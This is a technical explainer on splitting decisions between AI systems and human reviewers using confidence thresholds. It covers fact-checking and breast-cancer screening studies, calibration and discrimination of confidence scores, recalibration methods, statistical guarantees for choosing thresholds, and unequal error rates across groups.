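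When the researchers used the assisted answers in the full test, the best splits scored 69.3% with top-2 assistance and 69.2% with subtask delegation. Neither improved on routing to unaided people.

### Why the two results differ

In the fact-checking experiment, people were better than the AI on exactly the cases it was unsure about, and were right 62% of the time when it could only guess. In the second study, the questions the AI was least confident about were hard for people too. The AI got 37.7% of them right and the majority human answer was right on 35.2%, so handing all of them to people would have lowered accuracy.

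Access to information probably explains much of this. GPT-4o had to judge statements from memory, whereas participants in the first stage reported using an outside source for 64% of them. FACTS Search is the nearest equivalent among the nine sources, and it accounted for three of the four extra correct answers. On the 20 FACTS Search questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people got nine right and the AI got six. The questions that only people got right were all easy to search for, such as one about the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. A search engine helps a non-specialist much less with a graduate-level physics problem, and Xu and colleagues caution that experts might have done better on such questions.

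Unaided people also trailed the AI by less in the fact-checking experiment (about 4 points) than in the broader one (19 points). The further people trail the AI on average, the fewer cases they can usually help with.

Splitting decisions produced similar gains on similar tasks. It added 1.6 points to the AI's accuracy in both the fact-checking experiment and FACTS Search. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of factual accuracy by Rishub Jain and others, where the AI scored 87.7%, people 80.6% and a combination of the two 89.3%, again 1.6 points above the AI alone. The exact match is a coincidence, and the FACTS Search figure rests on three questions. Still, anyone planning to split fact-checking should expect a gain of only a point or two, and should measure it again when the model changes. An AI that can search the web itself would have less of the uncertainty that made people useful.

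### Breast-cancer screening

Mammography looks well suited to splitting decisions between AI and radiologists. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and very few of the women screened have cancer (about 6 in 1,000 in Germany). If software could safely clear the plainly normal images, radiologists could spend their time on the others.

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues proposed "decision referral", in which software decides the examinations it is certain about and refers the rest to a radiologist. They tested it on past records of nearly 1.2 million mammograms from eight German sites, according to Ridley's *Radiologists and AI*. Hospital Healthcare reports that the combination caught 89.7% of cancers (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 93.8% of healthy women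 (its specificity). Both figures were better than those of a radiologist or the AI alone. The software could have decided 60.7% of the scans without a radiologist. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

*Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (Dvijotham and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called CoDoC. It learns from past cases at which AI scores clinicians make better decisions than the AI, rather than assuming that an uncertain AI needs a person. Clinicians would read only the cases it defers to them. On records from a UK screening programme, CoDoC cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers and reduced clinicians' work by 66%. As in the decision-referral study, these results were calculations of what would have happened to past patients.

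The German PRAIM study then put decision referral into daily use, but in a weaker form in which radiologists still read every examination, including those the software tagged as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. Vara's software tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and showed no prediction for the rest. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal, the software displayed an alert and the radiologist could reconsider.

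After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, while recalling slightly fewer women for further tests. The software's alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses that the radiologists would otherwise have missed. These are effects of assistance, since the software never made a final decision.

The study offers indirect evidence on automation. In the group with AI support, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of those women and found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with about six among the other examinations. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the software had cleared every normal-tagged examination alone, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower rather than the actual 2.5%.

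That calculation can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, because those are found only in the following years. The main comparison also depends on a statistical correction, because radiologists chose when to use the software and some used it mostly for examinations it had already tagged as normal. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, and the increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance.

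Sweden's MASAI trial avoided self-selection by assigning women at random. Its software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Again, a radiologist read every mammogram, and a second radiologist read only those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. Radiologists also saw the AI's findings, so the trial can't separate the effects of routing from those of assistance.

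The trial's final results cover 105,934 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with two readers and no AI. The true difference could lie between 35% fewer and 18% more, just within the 20% increase that the trial had set as its limit. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. This is strong evidence that software can decide which mammograms need a second reader, but the trial did not test whether software can replace the first reader.

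A Dutch study came closer to the original idea of leaving only uncertain examinations to people. Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that this approach cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the recall or detection rates. The study's lead researcher, Sarah Verboom, found that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was unsure about. A split can therefore save labour even when the uncertain cases are hard for both radiologists and the AI, as long as the AI is reliable on the others.

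### Tasks that suit a split

The evidence for a split is weakest where the AI far outperforms the available reviewers, as on graduate-level science questions answered by non-specialists. Escalating those cases takes up people's time and may make the answers worse. The evidence is also weak in deception detection, where people catch things that the AI misses, but the AI's confidence score does not predict when. For a task like that, an organisation would do better to route cases by type of threat, or to have people review every case, than to rely on a confidence threshold.

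Fact-checking is a more promising use because a reviewer can look up what the AI doesn't know, although the gain in accuracy is small.

The evidence for splitting decisions is strongest in high-volume screening, because most cases are easy and even a cautious threshold removes a lot of work. The threshold still has to suit the place where it is used. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 past cases from Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation where the software replaced the second of two readers, reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. The researchers then ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, and had to reset its threshold because the new cases differed too much from the old ones.

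## Getting a confidence score that a threshold can rely on

A confidence threshold needs a score with both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that decisions scored 0.90 are right nine times in ten. Discrimination means that the AI's wrong decisions tend to get lower scores than its right ones. A score can have either property without the other.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

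Expected calibration error measures how far confidence scores are from the AI's actual accuracy, with zero being best. Software sorts the cases into groups by score, finds the gap between each group's average score and its accuracy, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score that ranks every correct decision above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has 0.5.

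The table applies three different scores to the running example of 1,000 cases a day, in which the AI makes 94 errors and the best threshold is 0.85.

| Scores for the groups of 700, 200 and 100 cases | Calibration error | AUROC | Cases escalated at 0.85 | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.80 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.83 | 300 | 1,180 |
| 0.906 for every case | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1,880 |
| 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.067 | 0.83 | 0 | 1,880 |

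The second score is perfectly calibrated, because the AI is right on 90.6% of all cases, but it is useless for routing because any threshold sends either every case to a person or none. The third score is overconfident but ranks the cases correctly, so raising the threshold to 0.97 would escalate the same 300 cases as the first score. Labelled cases can therefore fix poor calibration, but not a score that doesn't separate right decisions from wrong ones.

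Real systems can also do better on one of these two properties and worse on the other. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares three sizes of a model that outputs probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The largest had a higher calibration error, but it was the best of the three at giving its mistakes lower confidence than its correct answers. When the least confident 20% of decisions were set aside, it was right on 94.7% of the rest, compared with 92.5% for the smallest.

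### Where a language model's confidence comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model a question and the answer it gave, then asks for a number from 0 to 100. This stated confidence works with any model, but the numbers may hardly vary. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tried it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on 50 questions from AIME, a mathematics contest. The model gave a readable number for only three questions, and those numbers averaged 0.92, although it got nearly all the questions wrong.

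A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the answer is a single label such as "remove" or "keep", the probability of that label can serve as the confidence score. The probability of a long answer is harder to interpret, because it can be split among several ways of phrasing the same fact. One way around this is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "True" as the score.

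One way to score confidence is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. If 16 of 20 attempts give the same answer, the score is 0.80. Twenty attempts take 20 times as much computing as one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score.

Semantic entropy extends the idea to free text, where two answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing. Software groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Suppose eight of ten answers mean "Paris". Agreement is 0.80 whatever the other two are, but entropy is lower if both mean "Lyon" than if one means "Lyon" and the other "Nice". If entropy is converted to a score that runs from 0, when all ten answers differ in meaning, to 1, when they all mean the same, the first case scores 0.78 and the second 0.72.

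A separate scorer is a second model that rates the first one's output. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, had a reward model, which is trained to rate responses, choose the better of two responses. They used the gap between its two ratings as its confidence and sent pairs with a small gap to OpenAI's GPT-6. The combination beat GPT-6 alone by 2.8 percentage points on an easier set of comparisons but did 6.7 points worse on a harder one. A gap in ratings is also not a probability, so it has to be converted into one, using labelled cases, before it can go into the threshold formula.

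### Isotonic recalibration on a few points

Recalibration replaces each raw score with the accuracy observed at that score in labelled cases. Isotonic regression does this with the one constraint that a case with a higher raw score can never receive a lower new score. Here we apply it to 100 invented cases.

| Raw score | Cases | Right | Accuracy | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.50 |
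| 0.70 | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 34 | 85% | 0.85 |

The method starts with the lowest score and works upward. Accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, which satisfies the constraint, but then falls to 60%, so the method merges the groups at 0.70 and 0.80. Together they have 26 right out of 40, so both get a new score of 0.65. That is above the first group's 50% and below the last group's 85%, so no further merging is needed. If the merged score had fallen below 0.50, the method would have merged the first group as well.

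With a threshold of 0.80, the AI alone would have decided the cases with a raw score of 0.80. After recalibration, those cases go to a person, as they should, because the AI gets 40% of them wrong.

Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order of two cases. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor, also keeps the order. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) points out that temperature scaling therefore can't improve a rule that escalates a fixed share of the least certain cases. But it can make the probabilities usable in a cost calculation. In *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026), it cut calibration error from 0.089 to 0.033 without changing any predicted labels.

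Xu and colleagues applied both isotonic regression and Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve, to GPT-5-mini's stated confidence. Calibration error fell from 0.182 to 0.077 with isotonic regression and to 0.048 with Platt scaling. They still chose isotonic regression because its Brier score was slightly better, at 0.174 against 0.179. This score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so it reflects discrimination as well as calibration.

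Better calibration on one set of questions may not carry over fully to another. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained models to state more accurate confidence, then averaged that confidence over the attempts that agreed. Calibration error fell from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those in training. On unfamiliar questions it fell from 30.5 to 18.2, still above the 17.6 points for familiar questions before training.

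### A comparison of 39 scores

Xu and colleagues also calculated 19 raw confidence scores and 20 recalibrated versions from the same GPT-5-mini answers. Most of these scores used 20 attempts at each of 191 questions, chosen because the AI was unsure of them.

| Score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence, attempts that gave the commonest answer | 0.792 | 0.228 |
| Average stated confidence, all attempts | 0.759 | 0.229 |
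| The same after isotonic recalibration | 0.780 | 0.030 |
| Agreement multiplied by average stated confidence | 0.767 | 0.082 |

Agreement or entropy alone had an AUROC of about 0.69 to 0.73, so on these questions the model's stated confidence was more useful than the consistency of its answers. Recalibrated majority-vote confidence had the highest AUROC in the comparison, at 0.809, but that score covered all 1,586 questions, including many easier ones. Its lead may therefore come from the questions rather than the method.

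On the three deception tasks, no score had an AUROC above 0.523. The best one had a calibration error of only 0.053 after recalibration, so a score can be calibrated and still be unable to route cases. Most scores covered only 30 of the 306 conversations, but majority-vote confidence covered all of them and its AUROC was only 0.509.

### Letting the model decide when to escalate

An organisation can let the model choose whether to act or ask, instead of comparing a score with a threshold in software. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions and found that the models' implicit thresholds for this choice ranged from 53% to above 100%. A threshold can exceed 100% because the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and extended it.

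Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had a threshold of 56% in its small version and 81% in its large one. The six models the researchers tested escalated at least 68% of cases when given moral dilemmas for self-driving cars.

To estimate how accurate each model believed itself to be, the researchers removed the note stating the accuracy of a simple prediction rule. If a model escalates 30% of cases without the note, and also 30% when the note gives an accuracy of 85%, they count its self-estimate as 85%. This method is indirect, since it assumes that a model treats its own belief like a figure in the prompt.

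The researchers made this estimate for 304 combinations of a model and a type of case. The model was overconfident in 201 (66%) of them. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while average accuracy was 75% to 80%. Averaged over all tasks, GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated, with a self-estimate of 80% and an accuracy of 78%. But its self-estimate was as much as 38 points too low on some loan applications and as much as 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

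The researchers then restored the note and tried to improve the models' choices. They penalized an error four times as heavily as an escalation, so the model should escalate whenever the stated accuracy is below 75%. The table shows how often two models made the right choice.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
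| Extra reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

With reasoning alone, Qwen3.5-9B made better predictions but also escalated less, so reasoning didn't help overall. Stating the costs helped it only when it could reason about them. Even in the best result, about one choice in eight was wrong. Ordinary software could do this task perfectly by comparing the stated accuracy with 75%.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, almost eliminated these mistakes. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations that used the accuracy from the note to compare the expected cost of acting with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly in nearly every test, including on film ratings, which were not in its training data.

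The fine-tuned model still depended on the note. Without it, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from the wrong number. Its choices were then right about 84% of the time overall, but only 48% to 68% of the time when an error counted four times as much as an escalation, because at that ratio a small mistake in the accuracy figure can reverse the choice. Fine-tuning had taught the model to weigh errors against escalations but not to estimate its own accuracy, which still has to be measured on cases with known answers.

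### Reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the risk and coverage that each threshold would give. *GLiDE* (2026) defines risk as the error rate among the cases the AI decides alone. In the running example, a threshold of 0.85 gives 70% coverage and 2% risk. Lowering it to 0.70 raises coverage to 90% and risk to 6%. At a threshold of 0, the AI decides every case and the risk is 9.4%.

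The curve plots risk on the vertical axis against coverage on the horizontal axis, so a site can find the highest risk it accepts and read off the share of cases it can automate. A site that accepts 6% risk can automate 90% of the cases. If the score did not separate correct answers from errors, the curve would be flat at 9.4%, because the AI would be equally accurate whichever cases it kept. A perfect score would keep risk at zero up to 90.6% coverage. The area under the curve summarizes this in one number, and smaller is better.

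The curve doesn't show what happens to the escalated cases. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a small model passed its least confident answers to a larger one that was less accurate on the task. Passing on 10% of answers raised the pair's accuracy from 92.7% to 93.4%, but passing on half lowered it to 87.7%.

The curve can also fall while the model keeps making the most serious errors. The model in the crash-severity study missed 62% of the fatal and serious-injury crashes. Setting aside the 30% of records with the lowest confidence improved its overall results on the rest, but the share of severe crashes it identified among them changed only modestly.

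### A score that located the errors

JEV, a commercial service from TypeSafe AI, returns a verdict with a probability for each possible label and writes no text. Li and colleagues had it judge which of two AI responses was better and whether answers fitted the evidence supplied. They used the probability JEV gave to its chosen label as its confidence.

Across 4,850 judgments, JEV was right on 55% of those with a confidence below 0.6 and 98% of those with a confidence of 1. On the 3,744 judgments with a confidence of 0.9 or above, it was about as accurate as the much more expensive GPT-6 (94.7% against 94.4%). GPT-6 was more accurate on the other 1,106 (75.0% against 67.7%).

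The researchers then tested a threshold of 0.9, fixed in advance, on 1,610 new pairs of responses. It escalated 31.5% of them, and these contained 85% of JEV's errors. With GPT-6 deciding the escalated pairs, accuracy was 93.4%, 0.9 points above GPT-6 alone, for 41% of the fee. This is good evidence that a confidence score can find errors, but the test didn't cover human review. Every escalated pair went to a stronger model, and people might have found the same pairs just as hard.

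The score's quality also depended on the task. Its AUROC was 0.88 on ordinary comparisons and 0.73 on harder ones involving reasoning, mathematics and code. On general responses with no reference to check against, the AUROC was 0.50, yet JEV's average confidence was 0.91. Recalibrating with temperature scaling, fitted on a small labelled sample, improved JEV's probabilities for fact-checking but made them worse for both sets of comparisons.

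### Signs of a bad score in operation

Confident errors are the hardest problem to notice because those cases never reach a reviewer. To find them, a site has to check a sample of the decisions the AI made alone and compare its error rate with the rate the scores predict. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that scores that are too high by a fixed amount have the same effect as a threshold that is too low by that amount. If every score in the running example were 0.10 too high, the 200 cases at 0.80 would score 0.90 and pass the 0.85 threshold, and the daily cost would rise from 1,180 to 1,380.

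A more accurate model can still have a confidence score that is less reliable for setting a threshold. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than JEV on both sets of comparisons that Li and colleagues used. But 53% of its errors on the ordinary set and 68% on the harder one had a confidence of 0.9 or above, compared with 21% and 12% of JEV's.

A bad score can also fill the queue with easy cases. In the running example, the AI would have been right on 220 of the 300 escalated cases. If a check found that it would have been right on 290 instead, the score would be underconfident, and recalibration would shorten the queue. If the AI were equally accurate on the cases it escalated and the ones it kept, the score would not discriminate between right and wrong decisions, and the site would need a different score.

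Scores can drift after a model update, even if nobody changes the prompt or the threshold. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus the same research papers to review. With one prompt, version 4.6 accepted 95% of them and version 5.5 accepted 21%. Stated confidence can also shift within a conversation. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) found that calibration error rose significantly over five turns in two of three models. A site should therefore collect the score at the same point in the conversation that it used when setting the threshold.

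*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of cases with known properties, such as labels that people agreed on, and rerunning it whenever the model or its settings change. *RADE* (2026) suggests counting the cases in such a set that switch outcomes, for example from "answer" to "escalate". This shows which cases to inspect, but not whether the changes are improvements.

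The right response depends on what has changed, as Zhang and Yang (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* when they compared old and new versions of models that rate research proposals. Their models gave quality ratings rather than confidence scores, but the same faults can affect both. If the scores have all moved up or down but kept their order, recalibration is enough. If the order has changed, the new scores can't be worked out from the old ones, so the site has to score the cases again. In the worst failure, 93% of proposals received the same rating after an update to Mistral-Small. The model still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so its output looked normal to readers. Zhang and Yang advise against switching to a version that fails in this way, and estimate that a test of about 200 calls can detect the problem beforehand.

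## Learning a threshold for each type of task

An organisation with a usable confidence score still has to choose a threshold, and one threshold rarely suits every task. Suppose users of the discussion site report some comments as spam and others as threats of violence. The same system handles both types of report, with calibrated scores for each, but the harm from a mistake differs, and so do the reviewers. The figures in this example are invented.

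| | Spam | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong decision, in reviews | 5 | 50 |
| Reviewers' error rate | 10% | 4% |
| Best threshold (1 − c/L − e) | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Expected cost if the AI decides a case scored 0.85 | 0.75 | 7.50 |
| Expected cost if a person decides it | 1.50 | 3.00 |

At a confidence score of 0.85, the AI should decide a spam report but a person should decide a threat, so any shared threshold assigns one of them wrongly. A threshold of 0.85 or less leaves each such threat to the AI, which wastes 4.50, and a higher threshold sends each such spam report to a person, which wastes 0.75.

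Calibration can differ between tasks too. Li and colleagues compared thresholds for JEV, the judging service that passed its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 in their tests. On ordinary comparisons of two responses, JEV could stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy without escalating anything. To do the same on fact-checking, the threshold had to be 0.80, which escalated 11% of answers, and on harder comparisons it had to be 0.99, which escalated 90%. No single recalibration would have fixed this, because temperature scaling fitted to a small sample from each task made the probabilities more extreme for ordinary comparisons and less extreme for the other two tasks.

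### The fitting procedure

The site first sorts its cases into types by the kind of decision, how serious an error would be and who will review it, using only information available before anyone decides the case. Changing the form of the question can also create a new type. JEV can choose between two labels or give the probability that a statement is true. Over 48 examples, the probabilities from these two methods differed by 0.055 on average, which is enough to change who decides a case near a threshold.

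Next, the site draws a random sample of cases from each type, including cases with high scores. Every case needs the AI's answer and score, a reviewer's answer, and a correct answer that depends on neither. The reviewers should work as they will in practice. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the majority vote was right on 49.9% of questions, while people answering individually were right on 43.5%. A threshold fitted to a panel's answers would therefore be too high for a site that gives each case to one person.

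The site then recalibrates the scores and searches for a threshold on one part of the sample. For each candidate threshold, software adds up the AI's errors at or above it, the reviewers' errors below it and the cost of the reviews. It then picks the threshold with the lowest total. Within one task type, recalibration barely affects this search, because it doesn't reverse the order of any cases, but it lets the site compare the result with the formula. If the search gives 0.60 and the formula gives 0.85, the sample may be too small, or the reviewers' accuracy may vary more than the formula assumes.

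Finally, the site measures how well the chosen threshold performs on the rest of the sample. A threshold usually performs better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones, because some of its advantage over the other candidates is due to chance.

For each group of tasks, Xu and colleagues tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the highest combined accuracy, without accounting for people's time. They used the same 634 questions, 40% of the total, to recalibrate the confidence scores and to choose the thresholds, which can make the recalibrated scores look too good. A three-way split would avoid that but leave fewer questions for each step. The three deception sources had only 40, 40 and 42 of these questions, so the researchers pooled them under one threshold. The other five sources had between 58 and 155 each.

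The paper doesn't state the thresholds, but they must have been low, since the AI kept roughly 93% to 99% of the questions. Of the 85 test questions that only people got right, nine went to people. The AI's average confidence was 0.25 on those nine and 0.70 on the 76 it kept. Even a threshold chosen by looking at the test answers reached only 69.5% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for the fitted thresholds, so the main weakness was the AI's confidence score rather than the method of choosing thresholds.

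A more flexible rule did worse where data were scarce. It had one threshold for the AI's confidence and another for people's confidence in their own answers, which gave 10,201 combinations to search. For the questions where the AI was least confident, the researchers had 69 cases for fitting the thresholds, 13 of them about deception. On the 17 deception questions in the test, the fitted rule scored no better than if people had answered them all. Compared with leaving those questions to the AI, it gained one correct answer and lost six. Over all 122 low-confidence test questions, it was right on 36.1%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone and 40.2% for the single-threshold rule.

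### How many labelled cases a claim needs

Suppose the site wants to claim that the AI is wrong on at most 2% of the cases it decides alone. It fixes a threshold, then labels n random cases above it and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.98^n. That chance drops below 5% at n = 149, so 149 cases without an error support the claim with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the number of cases needed is 3 divided by the maximum error rate, or about 300 for a limit of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%.

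The site needs 236 cases if the sample contains one error and 313 if it contains two. Only cases above the threshold count, so if 70% of cases are above it, a random sample of all cases has to contain about 213 to yield 149 above the threshold.

The AI's true error rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. An AI with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through 149 cases without an error only 47% of the time. In the running example, the AI errs on exactly 2% of its most confident cases, so it would pass about one time in 20.

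The figure of 149 applies to a single threshold fixed in advance. Each bad threshold has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so a site that tries many is more likely to accept a bad one. With 20 unrelated bad thresholds, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes would be 64%. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their cases, so the real risk is smaller, but it still grows with the number of thresholds tried.

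*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the search as a set of hypothesis tests. Each test starts by assuming that a threshold's error rate is above the limit. Software calculates a p-value, which measures how surprising the labelled cases would be if that were true, and approves the threshold only if the p-value is small enough. The tests are designed to keep the chance of approving even one bad threshold at or below 5%.

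The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 101 thresholds, each has to pass at about 0.05%, which requires 377 cases without an error instead of 149.

Fixed-sequence testing usually needs fewer labels. The site sets the order of the tests before looking at the labels, for example from 0.95 down in steps of 0.01. It tests each threshold at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. Any threshold that passed before then is safe to use, and the lowest of these automates the most cases. A very strict starting threshold may have too few cases above it to pass, which would end the sequence at once, so Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, with the 5% divided among them. A site with plenty of labels can instead choose a threshold using half of them and test it on the other half, where the figure of 149 applies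 again.

### Guarantees that hold on average

*Learn then Test* limits the chance of choosing a bad threshold. Conformal risk control instead limits the average loss on the next case, where the average covers all the samples the site might have drawn. It chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

(total loss on n labelled cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next case. If the loss is 1 when the AI decides a case alone and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise, a site with 999 labelled cases and a 2% limit can accept 19 errors. The running example has almost the same number of cases. Automating the cases scored 0.98 gives 14 errors, and adding those scored 0.80 brings the total to 54, so the method would choose a threshold just above 0.80.

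The limit here is on errors as a share of all cases, which can't increase as the threshold rises, but errors as a share of *automated* cases can. If the AI decides 100 cases and gets two wrong, its error rate is 2%. If a higher threshold sends 40 of those cases to people, and the AI had all 40 right, the rate on the remaining 60 is 3.3%. The original guarantee doesn't hold for a loss that can increase in this way.

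Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves a weaker guarantee for this case. Its strength depends on K, the largest number of places in the ranked list of cases that the chosen threshold moves when software removes any one case. For limits below 50%, the average error rate among automated cases is at most

limit + 2 × (1 − limit) × (average K) / (n + 1)

With 999 cases, a limit of 2% and an average K of 5, this comes to about 3%, so a site that needs 2% should aim for 1%. K tends to be small when the score ranks cases well, because the error rate then crosses the limit cleanly. If the error rate hovers around the limit, removing one case can move the threshold a long way. The site has to estimate the average K by resampling its own data, so in practice the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. *LEC* (2025) also gives an average guarantee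 for errors among automated cases. It tests each threshold against a condition corrected for sample size and, of those that pass, keeps the one that automates the most cases.

When a guarantee holds only on average across samples, a site with an unlucky sample can exceed the limit for as long as it uses the resulting threshold. *Learn then Test* is therefore the better choice for a site that will set a threshold once and use it to automate thousands of cases. Both approaches assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones.

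### A rule for about 100 labels

Li and colleagues set a limit on lost accuracy instead of on errors. They ran JEV and GPT-6 on the same labelled items and simulated the split at each threshold. An item counted as −1 if the split got it wrong and GPT-6 alone got it right, +1 if the reverse was true, and 0 otherwise. They then chose the lowest threshold for which

average − 1.645 × (standard deviation / √n) ≥ −0.02

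The system accepts a threshold only if even a pessimistic estimate of the loss stays within two percentage points, and it escalates everything if no threshold qualifies. On one set of 100 comparisons, a threshold of 0.90 had an average loss of exactly two points, which a rule based on the average alone would have accepted. The pessimistic estimate was a loss of 4.3 points, so the system raised the threshold to 0.95.

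The researchers tested both rules by repeatedly drawing small samples from a pool of ordinary and harder comparisons. In 40% to 50% of draws, the rule based on the average chose a threshold that lost more than two points, and adding labels didn't help. With 96 labels, the pessimistic rule cut this share to about 5%, and to 0.6% when each kind of comparison had its own threshold. Pooled samples led to poor thresholds because ordinary comparisons dominated them and made a low threshold look safe for the harder ones.

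In a live test on two new sets of comparisons, the rule set thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. With these thresholds, the split matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly on 570 new pairs, but it escalated 74% of them and saved only a quarter of the fee.

A site could use the same rule with human reviewers in GPT-6's place, but the formula has a weakness in small samples. If the split and the reviewers are right on exactly the same cases, the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives zero uncertainty whether there were 10 cases or 1,000. But even 100 cases without a loss can't rule out a true loss of nearly 3%. A site with much to lose from an error should use the exact counts in *Learn then Test*.

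### Task types with few cases

Setting a separate threshold for each type of task requires more labelling. For ten types, a site needs a total of 1,490 automated cases without an error to support a 2% limit on the error rate for each, or 2,630 if it wants 95% confidence that all ten limits hold at once. A rare type may not have enough cases in a year. With 40 cases and no errors, the number Xu and colleagues had for fitting two of the deception tasks, a site could claim only that the error rate is below about 7%.

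Full pooling treats several types of task as one, as Xu and colleagues did with deception. It gives a steadier estimate but assumes the types need the same threshold. In their test, people did slightly better than the AI on one deception source and much worse on another, so a threshold suited to one would work poorly for the other.

Partial pooling combines a type's own results with those of similar types, and gives the type's own results more weight as they accumulate. Suppose reviewers are wrong on 10% of cases across the site, but on 5 of the 20 labelled cases of a rare type. The site might treat the general figure as equivalent to 30 extra cases, of which reviewers get 3 wrong. The combined estimate is then 8 errors in 50, or 16%. At a cost ratio of 20, the threshold is 0.79, compared with 0.85 under full pooling and 0.70 using the 20 cases alone. If reviewers were wrong on 50 of 200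 cases of that type, the estimate would be 23% and the threshold 0.72.

The weight of 30 cases is a judgment, but data can inform it. The less the common task types differ from one another, the more weight the general figure deserves. Partial pooling is a good way to choose a threshold, but it can't guarantee that the rare type stays within an error limit, because much of the evidence comes from other tasks. Until the site has enough cases of the rare type, it can send them all to people if its reviewers are reliable. This adds little work because the type is rare, and it produces the missing labels.

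### Unequal errors across groups of people

A threshold can keep the overall error rate for a task within its limit even when some groups face a much higher rate. Suppose the limit is 2%, and the AI decides 900 comments in standard English and gets 1% wrong, then decides 100 in a dialect that was rare in its training data and gets 11% wrong. That is 20 errors in 1,000, which meets the limit, but the error rate for dialect speakers is 11 times the rate for standard English speakers.

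Raising the threshold doesn't always help. If many of the AI's errors on dialect comments have high confidence, a stricter threshold might lower the error rate from 4% to 1% for standard English but only from 12% to 11% for the dialect. Overall accuracy would improve, but the dialect's error rate would go from 3 times that of standard English to 11 times. If the AI is instead underconfident about one group, more of that group's cases go to people, and its members can wait longer for a decision.

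To find such gaps, a site has to compare each group's escalation rate, error rate among automated cases and error rate after review. The sample sizes above apply to each group separately, so a small group may need extra sampling. One remedy is to recalibrate with features that explain the gap, such as the language of the comment. Another is to set a single threshold strict enough for the group with the worst results, but this means more reviews for every group. Separate thresholds can even out error rates between groups, but they may be illegal where race or sex defines the groups.

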